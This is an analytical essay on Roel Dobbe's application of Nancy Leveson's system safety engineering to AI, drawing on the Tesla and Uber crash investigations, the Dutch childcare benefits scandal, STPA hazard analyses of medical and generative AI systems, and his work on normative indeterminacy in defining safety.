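# Roel Dobbe's system safety approach to AI

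## Leveson's seven lessons on safety and how Dobbe applies them to AI

System safety is the engineering discipline that identifies, eliminates and controls hazards across a system's whole life, including its management and regulation. American aerospace engineers started it in the 1950s, when military aircraft and ballistic missiles had become too complex for older methods. Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later reworked it for software-controlled machines. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argues that work on AI safety should start from system safety, and that most of it so far has not.

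Dobbe trained as a control engineer, with a master's degree in systems and control from Delft in 2010 and a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences from Berkeley in 2018, according to TU Delft. He was one of the first postdoctoral researchers at the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social effects of AI, before returning to Delft, where he directs the Sociotechnical AI Systems Lab. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written with Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz, deals with disagreement over what an AI system ought to do. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the fullest statement of his approach, takes seven lessons from Leveson and works out what each would mean for AI. His policy brief *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) uses the same ideas to critique the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts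 of the risks of general-purpose AI.

### From broken parts to missing constraints

Older accident models trace a chain of events back from the injury. For example, corrosion weakens a tank, the tank bursts, and fragments hit a worker. To prevent a repeat, engineers break the chain, say by choosing a metal that does not corrode. Leveson (2004) grants that such models work well for relatively simple systems and for losses caused by the failure of a physical part, but she objects that many modern accidents involve no broken part. One example in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, as legs of that kind normally do. The software, following its requirements, treated the signals as a sign of touchdown and shut off the descent engines. The spacecraft crashed even though neither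 the legs nor the software had failed.

Leveson therefore treats an accident as a failure of control, in which the controls that should have kept the system within limits were missing or inadequate. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) illustrates her terms with a chemical plant. A *loss* is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, in this case death, illness or injury from toxic chemicals. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions, in this case an uncontrolled release of the chemicals. Whether a release kills anyone depends on the wind and on who lives nearby, which the plant's designers cannot change, so Leveson defines the hazard as something they can change. The matching *safety constraint* is that the plant must not release toxic chemicals.

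*Control* here means anything that enforces the constraint, such as a thick tank wall, shut-off software, a maintenance procedure, an environmental law or a habit of reporting leaks. The people, organisations and machines that do the enforcing, and the feedback they receive from gauges and inspections, make up the *safety control structure*. The *system* includes all of these as well as the pipes. Safety is an *emergent property* of that system, which means it arises from the interaction of the parts and can't be found in any one of them. An engineer who tests a valve on a bench can learn whether it closes, but not whether the night shift has orders to override it and keep the line running.

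Dobbe's central argument in the 2022 chapter applies this to AI. AI harms arise from interactions among a model, the people who use it or live with its outputs, and the institutions around them. People can therefore secure safety only by acting across all of these parts, not by working on the model alone.

Work on models is still worthwhile under this conclusion, just as testing valves is under Leveson's. The premise about interaction is also a matter of degree. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, a 2026 paper in Leveson's tradition, concedes that many losses still result from component failures, while accidents among parts that all work as designed are growing in number and importance. Dobbe's evidence that interaction matters so much in AI consists largely of cases, so his argument depends a good deal on how well those cases withstand scrutiny.

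### Reliability is not safety

Leveson's first lesson is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A chemical plant may reliably meet its production targets while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. Reliability and safety can also conflict. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it does more damage when it bursts because the pressure is higher. Leveson's later paper *Safety-III* gives the example of a gun, which fires just as reliably in an empty desert as in a crowded mall but is more dangerous in the mall.

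Dobbe's best-known AI examples, from the 2025 brief, show that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Facial recognition has become steadily more accurate, but when used maliciously, an accurate system marginalises people more dependably than a poor one would. Aviation, by contrast, uses AI models to predict the weather even though some predictions are wrong. Dobbe writes that these errors may cost money but are typically acceptable, because live measurements correct the forecast and pilots train for sudden changes.

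The weather example is the stronger of the two, but an unreliable forecast is safe only because the instruments and pilots are reliable. The facial recognition example fits less well. Leveson's 2011 book defines an accident as an event with an unplanned loss, and a police force that uses good software to harass a minority has planned the loss. Her later definition of safety, freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, does cover the case if the people under surveillance count as stakeholders.

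A reliable plant is also safe to the extent that its requirements cover safety, for example by including "release no toxins." But someone has to know which requirements to write. Leveson attributes nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. If she is right, the hard part of safety is writing the correct requirements, and reliability tests can't check that because they take the requirements as given.

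Dobbe's 2022 chapter uses the example of predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will occur. Developers can adjust such a model until its outputs pass a statistical test of fairness. But officers who already over-police certain neighbourhoods will still make more arrests there, and those arrests will become new training data. The fairness test does not cover this feedback, so the bias will return. Dobbe proposes looking for hazards at the level of the system, with a boundary wide enough to include the source of the data and the police station that acts on the predictions, so that designers have to deal with discriminatory policing before release.

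### The Tesla crash near Williston

Leveson's second lesson is that an accident is a process involving a whole sociotechnical system, which a chain of events cannot adequately describe. Dobbe applies this to the death of Joshua Brown. On 7 May 2016, Brown was travelling in a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot steering and maintaining the speed. An oncoming truck turned left across his side of the highway. Neither he nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer at about 74 mph and lost its roof.

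The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the crash. Its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributes to overreliance on automation. It adds that Autopilot's design contributed by letting drivers disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's own guidance warned against.

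Described as a chain of events, the crash happened because a truck turned across the car's path, the driver did not look up and the car did not brake. That account suggests telling truckers to yield and drivers to pay attention, and Tesla's first public statement did lean heavily on drivers' duty to keep their hands on the wheel. Dobbe instead asks which constraints were missing and who should have enforced them. He identifies two. The car must prevent prolonged driver disengagement, and Tesla must either make predictable events such as a crossing truck detectable or confine the vision system to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard. Dobbe infers these constraints from the NTSB's verdict, which he admits does not name them directly.

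Dobbe calls the vision system "faulty", which is a mistake by Leveson's definitions, but correcting it strengthens his case. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing its path, so the system had not failed in the engineering sense. The problem was that its requirements omitted this situation and drivers were free to use it on roads with cross traffic.

In 2019 a Tesla Model 3 drove under the side of a truck in Delray Beach, Florida, in much the same way, and its driver also died. This time the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for as a contributing factor. Such a limit is one of Dobbe's two constraints. It was still missing three years after the earlier crash, and advice to drivers could not have supplied it.

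### Whether to throw out the probabilities

Leveson's third lesson is that there may be better ways to understand and communicate risk than probabilistic risk analysis, which assigns a likelihood to each event in a chain and calculates the overall chance of a loss. The calculation commonly assumes that the events are independent. Suppose a plant has five safeguards, each out of order one day in ten. If the breakdowns are independent, all five will be out together one day in 100,000. If one maintenance budget pays for all of them and the company cuts it, all five could be out together as often as one day in ten. Leveson's example is the accident at Bhopal, which happened when several safeguards were out of service at once, among them the refrigeration unit, the flare tower and the vent scrubber. She traces this to management and engineering decisions with common roots, whereas a standard analysis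 would have made it look like a freak coincidence.

Dobbe sees a similar weakness in how developers train AI. Training adjusts a model to score better on an objective function. That may make a dangerous output less likely, but it cannot rule one out, and it combines many different dangerous situations into one number without specifying any of them. He wants developers to assume that the model will fail and show what happens when it does. The chapter proposes fail-safe mechanisms and an explicit process model, which is a human or automated controller's representation of the process it controls.

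Dobbe objects less to probability estimates than to people treating a low probability as a safeguard. Leveson gives an example from an Air Force system with two relief valves, which analysts correctly calculated were unlikely to fail at once. One day the operator sent the command to open the main valve, and an indicator light came on. The light showed only that the valve had power. The valve had stayed shut, but the operator saw no reason to open the backup, and the system exploded. If anyone had noticed the wiring beforehand, the sensible response would have been to rewire the light, not to estimate how often it might mislead. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, another 2026 paper, argues more generally that engineers can prevent whole classes of accident without predicting every scenario.

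This argument is more persuasive about design errors than about priorities. A hospital that cannot afford every safeguard has to compare likelihoods somehow, and airlines can tolerate bad forecasts partly because they know roughly how often forecasts are bad. The chapter gives no other method of ranking hazards. Leveson has recently said that her approach does not emphasise a probabilistic definition of risk, which is more compatible with using probabilities than Dobbe's call for a "shift" away from them.

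### The Uber crash in Tempe

Leveson's fourth lesson is that operator error is a product of the operator's environment, so anyone who wants fewer errors must change that environment. She recounts that 16,000 American railway workers died while coupling cars between 1888 and 1894. Managers blamed the deaths on careless workers. Congress made automatic couplers compulsory in 1893, and within three years the death rate had dropped by 35 per cent.

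Dobbe's AI example is the death of Elaine Herzberg. An Uber test car struck her in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with one employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The employee was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. Press coverage concentrated on her, and in a way the investigators did too. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and finds that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

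In the same report, the board called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also faulted Arizona's transport department for lax oversight and Herzberg for crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired.

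Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reanalysed the crash using 48 official, corporate and press documents. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept switching its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each switch erased the record of her movement that the software needed to predict her path. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at this point to reduce false alarms, so the operator heard a warning only 0.2 seconds before the collision. By then the software would not brake hard, because Uber had left the response to unavoidable crashes to the operator. Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was on. Five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and it had no safety management system,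 formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager for its tests.

Dobbe argues that the designers' mental model of the car had diverged from the operator's. Designers work from an idealised system, while operators learn the actual one by using it and often have good reasons to depart from the written procedure. He proposes keeping these models aligned with each other and with those of the people a system affects, and he borrows three design principles from Leveson: redundant paths, so that a single error cannot block a rescue; incremental control, so that the operator has time and feedback to act; and tolerance for error, so that people can notice a mistake while they can still undo it. All three were missing in Tempe. Uber had disabled Volvo's braking system, which would have provided a redundant path. The operator had only 0.2 seconds of warning, too little time to act. No formal system checked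 whether she was watching the road, although she had looked away 23 times in the last three minutes.

All this strongly supports the fourth lesson, but it does less for Leveson's wider theory. The NTSB traced the collision from the operator's phone use to Uber's management while still speaking of a probable cause and contributing factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). Investigators can therefore reach management by following a chain of events. Leveson would answer that a chain gives them no particular reason to go that far, and that the operator is always a convenient place to stop.

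This lesson is a reason to doubt human oversight, a popular safeguard in AI policy. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law relied on it, but Dobbe warns that such oversight can amount to rubber-stamping and leave a frontline worker to take the blame for a system she had little control over.

### Software and drift

Leveson's fifth lesson extends the first to software. A program can meet its specification and still cause an accident, so removing bugs does little for safety. Dobbe concludes that large language models, which developers struggle to hold to any reasonable safety requirements, are unsafe by design. He later developed this view under Leveson's phrase "the curse of flexibility". He proposes including software, and the cloud companies and contractors behind it, in the hazard analysis, for which Leveson devised a method called STPA.

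The sixth lesson is that systems tend to migrate towards higher risk over time, and do so predictably enough for people to catch it. It draws on the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that defences are likely to decay when pressure to cut costs dominates. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The first officer had gone back to the wheelhouse before anyone closed the doors, which was common practice on a tight schedule. Some years earlier, a sister ship had made the crossing safely with its doors open. Leveson points out that a run of luck like that leads people to take more risk, because they lower their estimate of the risk even though it hasn't changed. Uber's decision to drop the second operator may be another example, since its cars had driven the Tempe test circuit some 50,000 times.

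Dobbe infers that even a thorough hazard analysis before release is not enough for AI, and he proposes three kinds of feedback during operation. Audits should cover every level of the control structure, include the people the system affects, and not be punitive, since an organisation may change its behaviour when it expects an inspection. Investigators should resist the urge to settle on a single explanation, which the literature calls root cause seduction. Reporting systems should catch problems early, but they will not if the form is confusing, nobody follows up, or staff fear that a report will count against them.

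Boeing is a severe example of this drift. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after going into nosedives that the pilots could not stop. Faulty sensors and badly designed automation caused the dives, but the US House of Representatives, in Dobbe's summary of its findings, also identified financial pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo, mistaken assumptions about the technology and about how pilots would perform, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest between Boeing and the authorities, and too much influence by Boeing over its own oversight. The case is also awkward for Dobbe, because he holds up aviation as a model, and decades of system safety did not stop one of its leading companies from drifting.

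### Blame and Just Culture

Leveson's seventh lesson, which Dobbe regards as the most important, is that "Blame is the enemy of safety". People who expect punishment hide what they know, and an organisation that looks for someone to blame tends to stop learning once it finds them. Dobbe worries that the many gaps in accountability for AI will lead people to blame each other after each accident instead of trying to understand it. His remedy is Just Culture, an idea from Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot. Staff must feel safe to report problems to someone who can fix them, and the organisation must agree in advance how it will judge risky acts. Dekker's steps are to keep this process separate from performance reviews, allow appeals, and settle both who takes part and who chooses the participants, so that managers cannot simply impose the process from above.

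Dobbe says it is a misreading to think that system safety lets the guilty get away. He argues that it has produced better ways to structure individual responsibility because it assigns each constraint to somebody, and he cites aviation and healthcare as evidence. Dekker, whom Dobbe quotes in a 2022 talk, does not reject accountability either, but criticises organisations that respond *only* to calls for it. The United States separates accident investigation from liability. The NTSB assigns no fault, the law bars its reports from civil suits for damages, and courts settle liability.

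These replies are convincing when a nurse or test driver makes an honest mistake, but less so for Boeing, where the House found concealment and a promise not to blame would have protected very powerful people. The evidence from healthcare is also weaker than Dobbe suggests. In *Safety-III*, Leveson lists creating a "blame free culture" among many piecemeal efforts in American medicine that have not brought significant, widespread improvement. She attributes the gains that have occurred to redesigns of the whole system, such as changes to incentives and payment. A better culture probably has to be combined with the other six lessons.

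Dobbe closes the chapter with a caution about his own tools. Safety methods require people to formalise and model a system, and in doing so they "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships". For example, whoever draws the boundary around a predictive policing system helps to decide whose injuries count as losses. Dobbe thinks this is not necessarily bad if it is done openly. He wants vulnerable people to take part in these decisions, much as successful health systems have put patient safety at their centre, but he does not say who would make a police force include them.

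## How to find hazards in a system that contains AI

To find hazards, Dobbe starts from the *controller*, meaning any person, organisation or machine that steers a process. In an automated insulin system for people with diabetes, for example, a sensor measures glucose, software chooses a dose and a pump delivers it.

To keep a process safe, a controller must meet four conditions. Its goal must include the safety constraints. The controller of an insulin pump, for example, must lower glucose without letting it fall dangerously low. It must be able to act on the process. An insulin pump can lower glucose but cannot raise it, so it can't undo an overdose. The controller must also be able to observe the process, which becomes impossible if the glucose sensor comes loose. Finally, it needs a process model, which describes how the process works and what state it is in. A person who supervises software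 also needs a model of how the software behaves.

When the process model does not match the process, the controller can make four kinds of error. It can take a wrong action (such as giving too large a dose), omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. The list is useful because some of these errors are hard to see. For example, a tester who checks only the doses the software recommends will not notice when it fails to recommend a necessary dose.

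### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dobbe applies the four conditions to a scandal in which, he writes, Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many went deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars, and he reports divorces and suicides.

Dobbe's chapter moves from SyRI to the benefits scandal without a clear break, and the two cases are easy to confuse. SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a legal instrument that the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment used to look for benefit and tax fraud through risk profiles. In 2020 The Hague District Court struck it down for violating the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the legislation did not disclose which facts could justify a finding of increased risk. The families in the benefits scandal were subject to a different system, the tax authority's risk classification model.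 Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) list the two as separate failures in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*. The SyRI ruling is therefore not evidence about the tax authority's model. For evidence about that model, Dobbe cites the Dutch data protection authority, which concluded later in 2020 that the model had played a part in the scandal.

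In Dobbe's reading, the tax authority's system met none of the conditions. It informed decisions about families (action) using illegitimate inputs (observability). It did not represent how a false accusation affects a household (model), and it had no safeguards (goal). He argues that if the process model had included the families' finances and health, designers would have recognised a false accusation as a hazard. They could then have written constraints against it, including proper ways for families to contest a decision.

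Dobbe calls this the "sheer lack of a process model", which overstates the problem. The system had a goal, catching fraud, and the authority had ample power to act. But the system had no constraint that protected families and no information about what happened to them. The four conditions are also so broad that an analyst could probably find at least one unmet in most disasters, so the exercise is more useful for organising an explanation than for proving one.

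A report by the consultancy PwC, which the Dutch government published in 2021, allows a partial check. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, draws on it to reconstruct how the harm came about. Several divisions of the tax authority entered and changed fraud signals in one central database, each by its own standards, and caseworkers could not tell who had done what. The authority also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Risk models flagged any new signal about a person on the list for a caseworker to examine, and until 2019 the authority trained and tested those models on data from the same list. Being on the list made a further finding of fraud more likely, whether or not it was correct. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average. A checkbox labelled "1x1" meant that a case needed further assessment, but staff at the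 debt collection centre believed it meant proven fraud, and people lost their right to a personal payment plan as a result.

These findings support Dobbe's diagnosis of missing feedback and mistaken process models. They fit less well with his statement that AI played a central role, since muddled records and a misread checkbox can ruin a family without any machine learning. But they support his wider argument, because no test of the risk model could have revealed what the debt collectors thought the checkbox meant. Enbergs and colleagues already knew the outcome when they began, so their analysis can't show that someone using the same method beforehand would have found these hazards in time.

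### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method of hazard analysis, has four steps. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) introduces the first step with the example of a company repairing a roof, which extends easily to the other three.

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, in this case a worker's death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a worker near a bare edge. They also draw a boundary around what the company can control. It can put a fence on this roof but not on the neighbour's.
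2. They draw the control structure. Control actions run downwards, for example from the foreman to the crew, and feedback runs back up.
3. They take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe, using the four kinds of control error. The foreman's order to start work is unsafe if he gives it before the fence is up.
4. They look for loss scenarios, which explain why someone would take the unsafe action. The foreman may think the fence is up because nobody told him that the delivery was late.

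Each scenario then suggests a safety requirement. The company might, for instance, forbid work until someone has inspected the fence.

### Three AI systems

Most guidance on STPA concerns equipment such as nuclear plants. Shalaleh Rismani and AJung Moon of McGill University worked with Dobbe to study how well STPA suits AI. Their study, posted in 2024 and revised in 2026, applies STPA to three systems and uses that experience to develop a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

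| System | How the researchers gathered information | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| An alert for sepsis in preterm infants, using linear regression (Netherlands) | A meeting with the developer and data scientist, and a published paper on the project | Life or injury; time; the physician's reputation; patient privacy |
| Automated insulin dosing, using reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards (Canada) | Regular meetings over several months with two reinforcement learning researchers | Life or injury; quality of life; efficiency; money |
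| Storyboarding for videos with models that turn text into images | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, among experts on the models and artists who use them | Creativity; diversity; accessibility; efficiency; quality; reputation |

The researchers divided each system into three parts, such as data collection, model development and clinical use, and drew a control diagram for each part, nine in total. Only two of the 14 losses involve death or injury. Seven concern performance, and five are what the researchers call sociotechnical harms, such as the loss of privacy or creativity.

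The diagrams showed some problems outside the models. In the insulin case, no direct channel runs from the patient to the pump or the dosing software. A patient may feel faint, but the software receives only the glucose sensor's readings. In the storyboarding case, many of the unsafe control actions come from teams in offices. For example, the team that sets safety requirements has too many reviews to do and delivers late, so the product team launches with old filters. Those filters may let harmful images through or block legitimate requests.

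### Following the sepsis alert

Late-onset sepsis is an infection that newborns pick up from their surroundings after the first week of life. Its symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and the disease has often progressed far by the time a blood culture confirms it. Doctors therefore tend to prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, although these have side effects. The Dutch alert is meant to estimate the risk before a doctor suspects sepsis.

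The most serious loss in the analysis is the death or injury of an infant. One hazard that could lead to it is a physician diagnosing sepsis too late. An unsafe control action that can cause this delay is the physician not ordering a blood culture when the infant needs one. A loss scenario explains why a competent physician might fail to order one. The alert stays silent although the infant is ill, so the physician assumes the risk is low, and her process model no longer matches the infant's condition.

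Making the alert more sensitive to fix this makes another scenario on the researchers' list more likely, in which clinicians get so many false alarms that they ignore or disable the alert and miss the real ones. The hospital would have to address how doctors interpret an alarm, and the absence of one, as well as the threshold.

Other hazards begin earlier, in the training data. For example, the data may include features that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis, such as a test that doctors order when they are worried about it. The model can then score well by detecting the doctors' suspicion, even though it is meant to flag sepsis before they suspect it. Checking its accuracy on more records from the same hospital would not expose the mistake, because those records contain the same clue.

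The alert runs in the background for research, and clinicians make their decisions without it, so it has not harmed any infant in this way. The part of the analysis on clinical use therefore relies on simulated use.

### What had to change for AI

Rismani and colleagues conclude that the four steps carry over to AI with some adjustments. They widened the idea of a loss because AI can wrong people without injuring them. The PHASE guideline tells analysts to consider stakeholders' values, published lists of algorithmic harms and existing regulations, but how stakeholders should decide which losses count is a harder question. The guideline defines loss very broadly, and its examples of performance losses include "loss of venture capital". A list that may include both investors' money and an infant's life needs some order of priority. The guideline tells analysts to prioritise their findings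 but does not cover how to write safety requirements.

Another adjustment is to show who controls whom. If physicians may use the sepsis alert as they see fit, it only gives them feedback, and they sit above it in the control diagram. If the hospital requires them to use it, the alert moves above them and constrains what they do, even though its official role is still to support their decisions. The researchers drew both versions. A hospital manager could switch from the first to the second with a memo. The software and its accuracy would stay the same, but a false alarm would be more dangerous because physicians would have less freedom to disregard it.

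The researchers also added loss scenarios in which an AI system's capabilities change after its release, through retraining, updates or new uses, and its safeguards do not keep up. Leveson's lesson about drift already covers people who slowly relax their precautions, but these scenarios add changes in the system itself. The addition is sensible, though the case studies do not test it much, since neither the sepsis alert nor the insulin software was in clinical use. Under PHASE, analysts should update their work, especially when the control diagram changes. They could still miss a change in behaviour, because a retrained model can act quite differently while the diagram stays the same.

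### Would another method or another analyst do better?

The study did not compare PHASE with another method or measure whether it prevented any harm. Its supplement mentions an earlier comparison, on text-to-image models, between STPA and failure mode and effects analysis, an older technique that works through the ways each part can fail. The researchers report that STPA was more structured and considered hazards from the surrounding context, such as how a company organises its development. They also tried PHASE out on graduate students and at workshops, which helped them improve the guideline but could not show that it makes anything safer.

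Rismani and colleagues argue that auditing the sepsis model alone could show acceptable performance without revealing the danger that a clinician might misread the model. They are surely right, but an experienced neonatal nurse might identify the same danger without a diagram, and the study does not show how much the diagram adds. A better test would have several teams analyze the same system using different methods, then compare their lists of hazards with the incidents that later occurred.

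The results also depend on who does the analysis. The lead author carried out the steps for all three cases, and the co-authors reviewed the work. Another analyst might draw the boundaries elsewhere or leave out social factors. The researchers acknowledge this and propose that a diverse group of analysts work on the same system and compare their lists of hazards. They also want industry standards for good analysis, and they supply templates and a worked example. These remedies would help with omissions, but they do less for a limitation that the researchers trace to STPA itself. STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, which is a poor fit for colleagues who make a decision together.

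STPA also does not measure how large a risk is. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin note in *The Missing Variable* (2025) that even writers who favour system-theoretic methods for AI use STPA to identify risks, not to evaluate them. The paper proposes adjusting the usual estimate of risk by a factor between 0 and 2, which falls below 1 when the software, its operators and the organisation work well together and rises above 1 when they do not. However, it gives no fixed formula for the factor, so the value would still depend largely on the judgement of whoever assigns it.

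### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

If hazards arise throughout a system, fixing the model should leave many of them in place. Buszydlik and colleagues, including Dobbe, examined this in the case of a model that Rotterdam used to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine. The model drew on 315 features of each person, and officials could not readily interpret its scores. It prompted 22 per cent of the city's fraud investigations in 2019. Rotterdam retired it in 2021, and journalists later found that it had selected people from vulnerable groups significantly more often than expected.

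Explainable AI, a set of techniques that show why a model produced a given output, is a popular remedy for opaque models. The researchers used a form of STPA to describe five scenarios in which the city could lose control of the process. They generously assumed that explanations would be accurate and meaningful, but still concluded that they could reasonably mitigate only two of the scenarios. From their discussion, the two appear to be officials misreading the model's output and recipients struggling to challenge it.

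Explanations did little for the other three. Some of the data were unsuitable for profiling people at all, which is a matter for administrators and experts. The city did not tell recipients that a model had selected them, so they did not know to ask for an explanation. It also investigated some people repeatedly, and it would help more if officials checked how recently someone had been investigated than if they explained the model's reasoning.

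The researchers chose the scenarios themselves, and others might have divided them differently, so "two out of five" is not a measured proportion. They also worked from public documents after the city's welfare department declined an interview. The individual examples are more convincing than the count. It is hard to see how better explanations could have solved the problem of recipients who didn't know about the model.

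### What practitioners already notice

STPA would add little if the people who run these systems already thought in its terms. For *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve Dutch public professionals, including data scientists, managers and external supervisors, about the risks of machine learning. Their answers fell into five groups: complicated organisations, a weak safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data and algorithms, and the complexity of the systems. One interviewee described a citizen who kept suffering from wrong decisions. When all the agencies involved finally met, they discovered that the agency receiving the data understood it differently from the agency that had issued it.

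The interviewees did not mention several basic ideas in system safety, including explicit safety goals and constraints, a safety control structure and the tendency of systems to drift towards higher risk. Delfos and colleagues argue that these deserve more attention. They may well be right, but the interviews are weak evidence for it. When an interviewee mentioned something that system safety predicts, the researchers counted it in favour of the theory, and when nobody mentioned it, they treated its absence as a gap in practice. They said that a contradictory answer would count against them, but they took their initial categories from the theory, which makes such an answer harder to spot.

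Dobbe and a co-author gathered more concrete examples through interviews around two Dutch banks. At one bank, data scientists wrote the descriptions of the features in a model for detecting financial crime. The analysts who had to investigate the model's alerts found the descriptions too technical and wrote their own translation. At the other bank, a model picked customers to receive emails about investing, and an analyst checked its choices before the emails went out. He considered the check very important, but the model gave him only customer numbers, so he could hardly tell why it had picked those customers.

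## Who decides what counts as safe

A hazard analysis starts from a list of losses, and somebody has to decide what goes on the list. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) ask how people should settle such questions when they have no agreed standard.

Suppose a city plans to install cameras that pick wanted people out of a crowd. The software will sometimes pick the wrong person, so somebody has to decide how many wrongful stops are acceptable for each wanted person the police catch. If the residents already agree on a number but the developers don't know it, the developers face what Dobbe and colleagues call *normative uncertainty*, which they can resolve by asking the residents. If the residents have no agreed standard, the developers face *normative indeterminacy*, and a bigger survey would only measure the disagreement more precisely.

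Much AI safety research aims at value alignment, which means building systems that learn what people value. Dobbe and colleagues object that this assumes a precise description of human values already exists. They think people often have to work out the standard together, and keep revising it as a new system changes the situation they are arguing about.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) had not yet made this distinction in a preprint of the same name. They called the whole problem "normative uncertainty", although they already argued that it involved more than not knowing which norms are correct.

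### Three views of a heap of sand

Dobbe and colleagues think that "safe" is vague, as "heap" is. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, it eventually stops being a heap, but it seems absurd that any single grain made the difference. Philosophers use this puzzle to study vagueness, and Dobbe and colleagues sort existing work on AI safety and ethics by three views of the puzzle.

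*Epistemicists* believe that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap, even if nobody can ever find it. Dobbe and colleagues link this view to metanormativism, the search for rules on how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is right. They match it with preference learning, in which software infers what people want from how they behave. In the city example, this view implies that there is a correct number of wrongful stops and that enough data about the residents would help to find it. Dobbe and colleagues reply that people's behaviour may reveal too little, and that collecting more data may require surveillance, when the city's dispute is already about cameras.

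*Ontic incomparabilists* believe that even someone who knew every fact about the universe could not show exactly where a pile of grains stops being a heap. Dobbe and colleagues link them to value pluralism, which denies that any single scheme can rank all human values, and to refusal, the outright rejection of a system. One of their examples is Luke Stark, who compares facial recognition to plutonium and wants it regulated so strictly that hardly anyone uses it. They take refusal seriously, but doubt that it can lead to a more just society without other kinds of feedback.

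*Semantic indeterminists* believe that a heap is whatever a community agrees to call one. Romans and Persians could draw the line in different places while agreeing on the facts about the sand. On this view, the standard is fuzziness and the feedback is equitable outcomes, which developers pursue with statistical tests for bias between groups. But "fairness" means different things inside and outside machine learning, so someone still has to choose the test. Dobbe and colleagues see the same gap in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, which left the precise technical solutions to standards or to the provider's discretion.

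Dobbe and his co-authors want developers to use all three kinds of feedback and to add *dissent*, meaning objections to the agreed specification. For example, a resident who reports a false match by the city's face recognition system is giving ordinary feedback, but she is dissenting if she says that the city should not be matching faces at all.

The links between the views of vagueness and the AI practices are looser than this scheme suggests. Dobbe and his co-authors quoted Mark Zuckerberg's bet that a mathematical law governs whom and what people care about to illustrate semantic indeterminism in 2019, then epistemicism in 2021, where it fits better. Their account of moral uncertainty is also too narrow. They say that metanormativists need every option to be better than, worse than or equal to every other. But one of the papers they cite, by the philosopher William MacAskill, treats moral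 theories as voters because some theories only rank options and share no common scale. A person can also be unsure which moral theory is right without believing that vague words such as "heap" have sharp boundaries.

The practical advice holds despite these objections, because a city can survey its residents, audit its software for bias and keep a ban as an option whatever its officials believe about vagueness.

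### When neither option is better

Some choices stay hard even when the chooser knows all the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice. But the person may still have no preference after the raise, so the two careers were not equal. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

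The argument leaves open whether the careers can be compared at all. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that such options often can be, and she calls them *on a par*. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. She then considers a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang argues that one small step up the line cannot make two artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. If she is right, parity is a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

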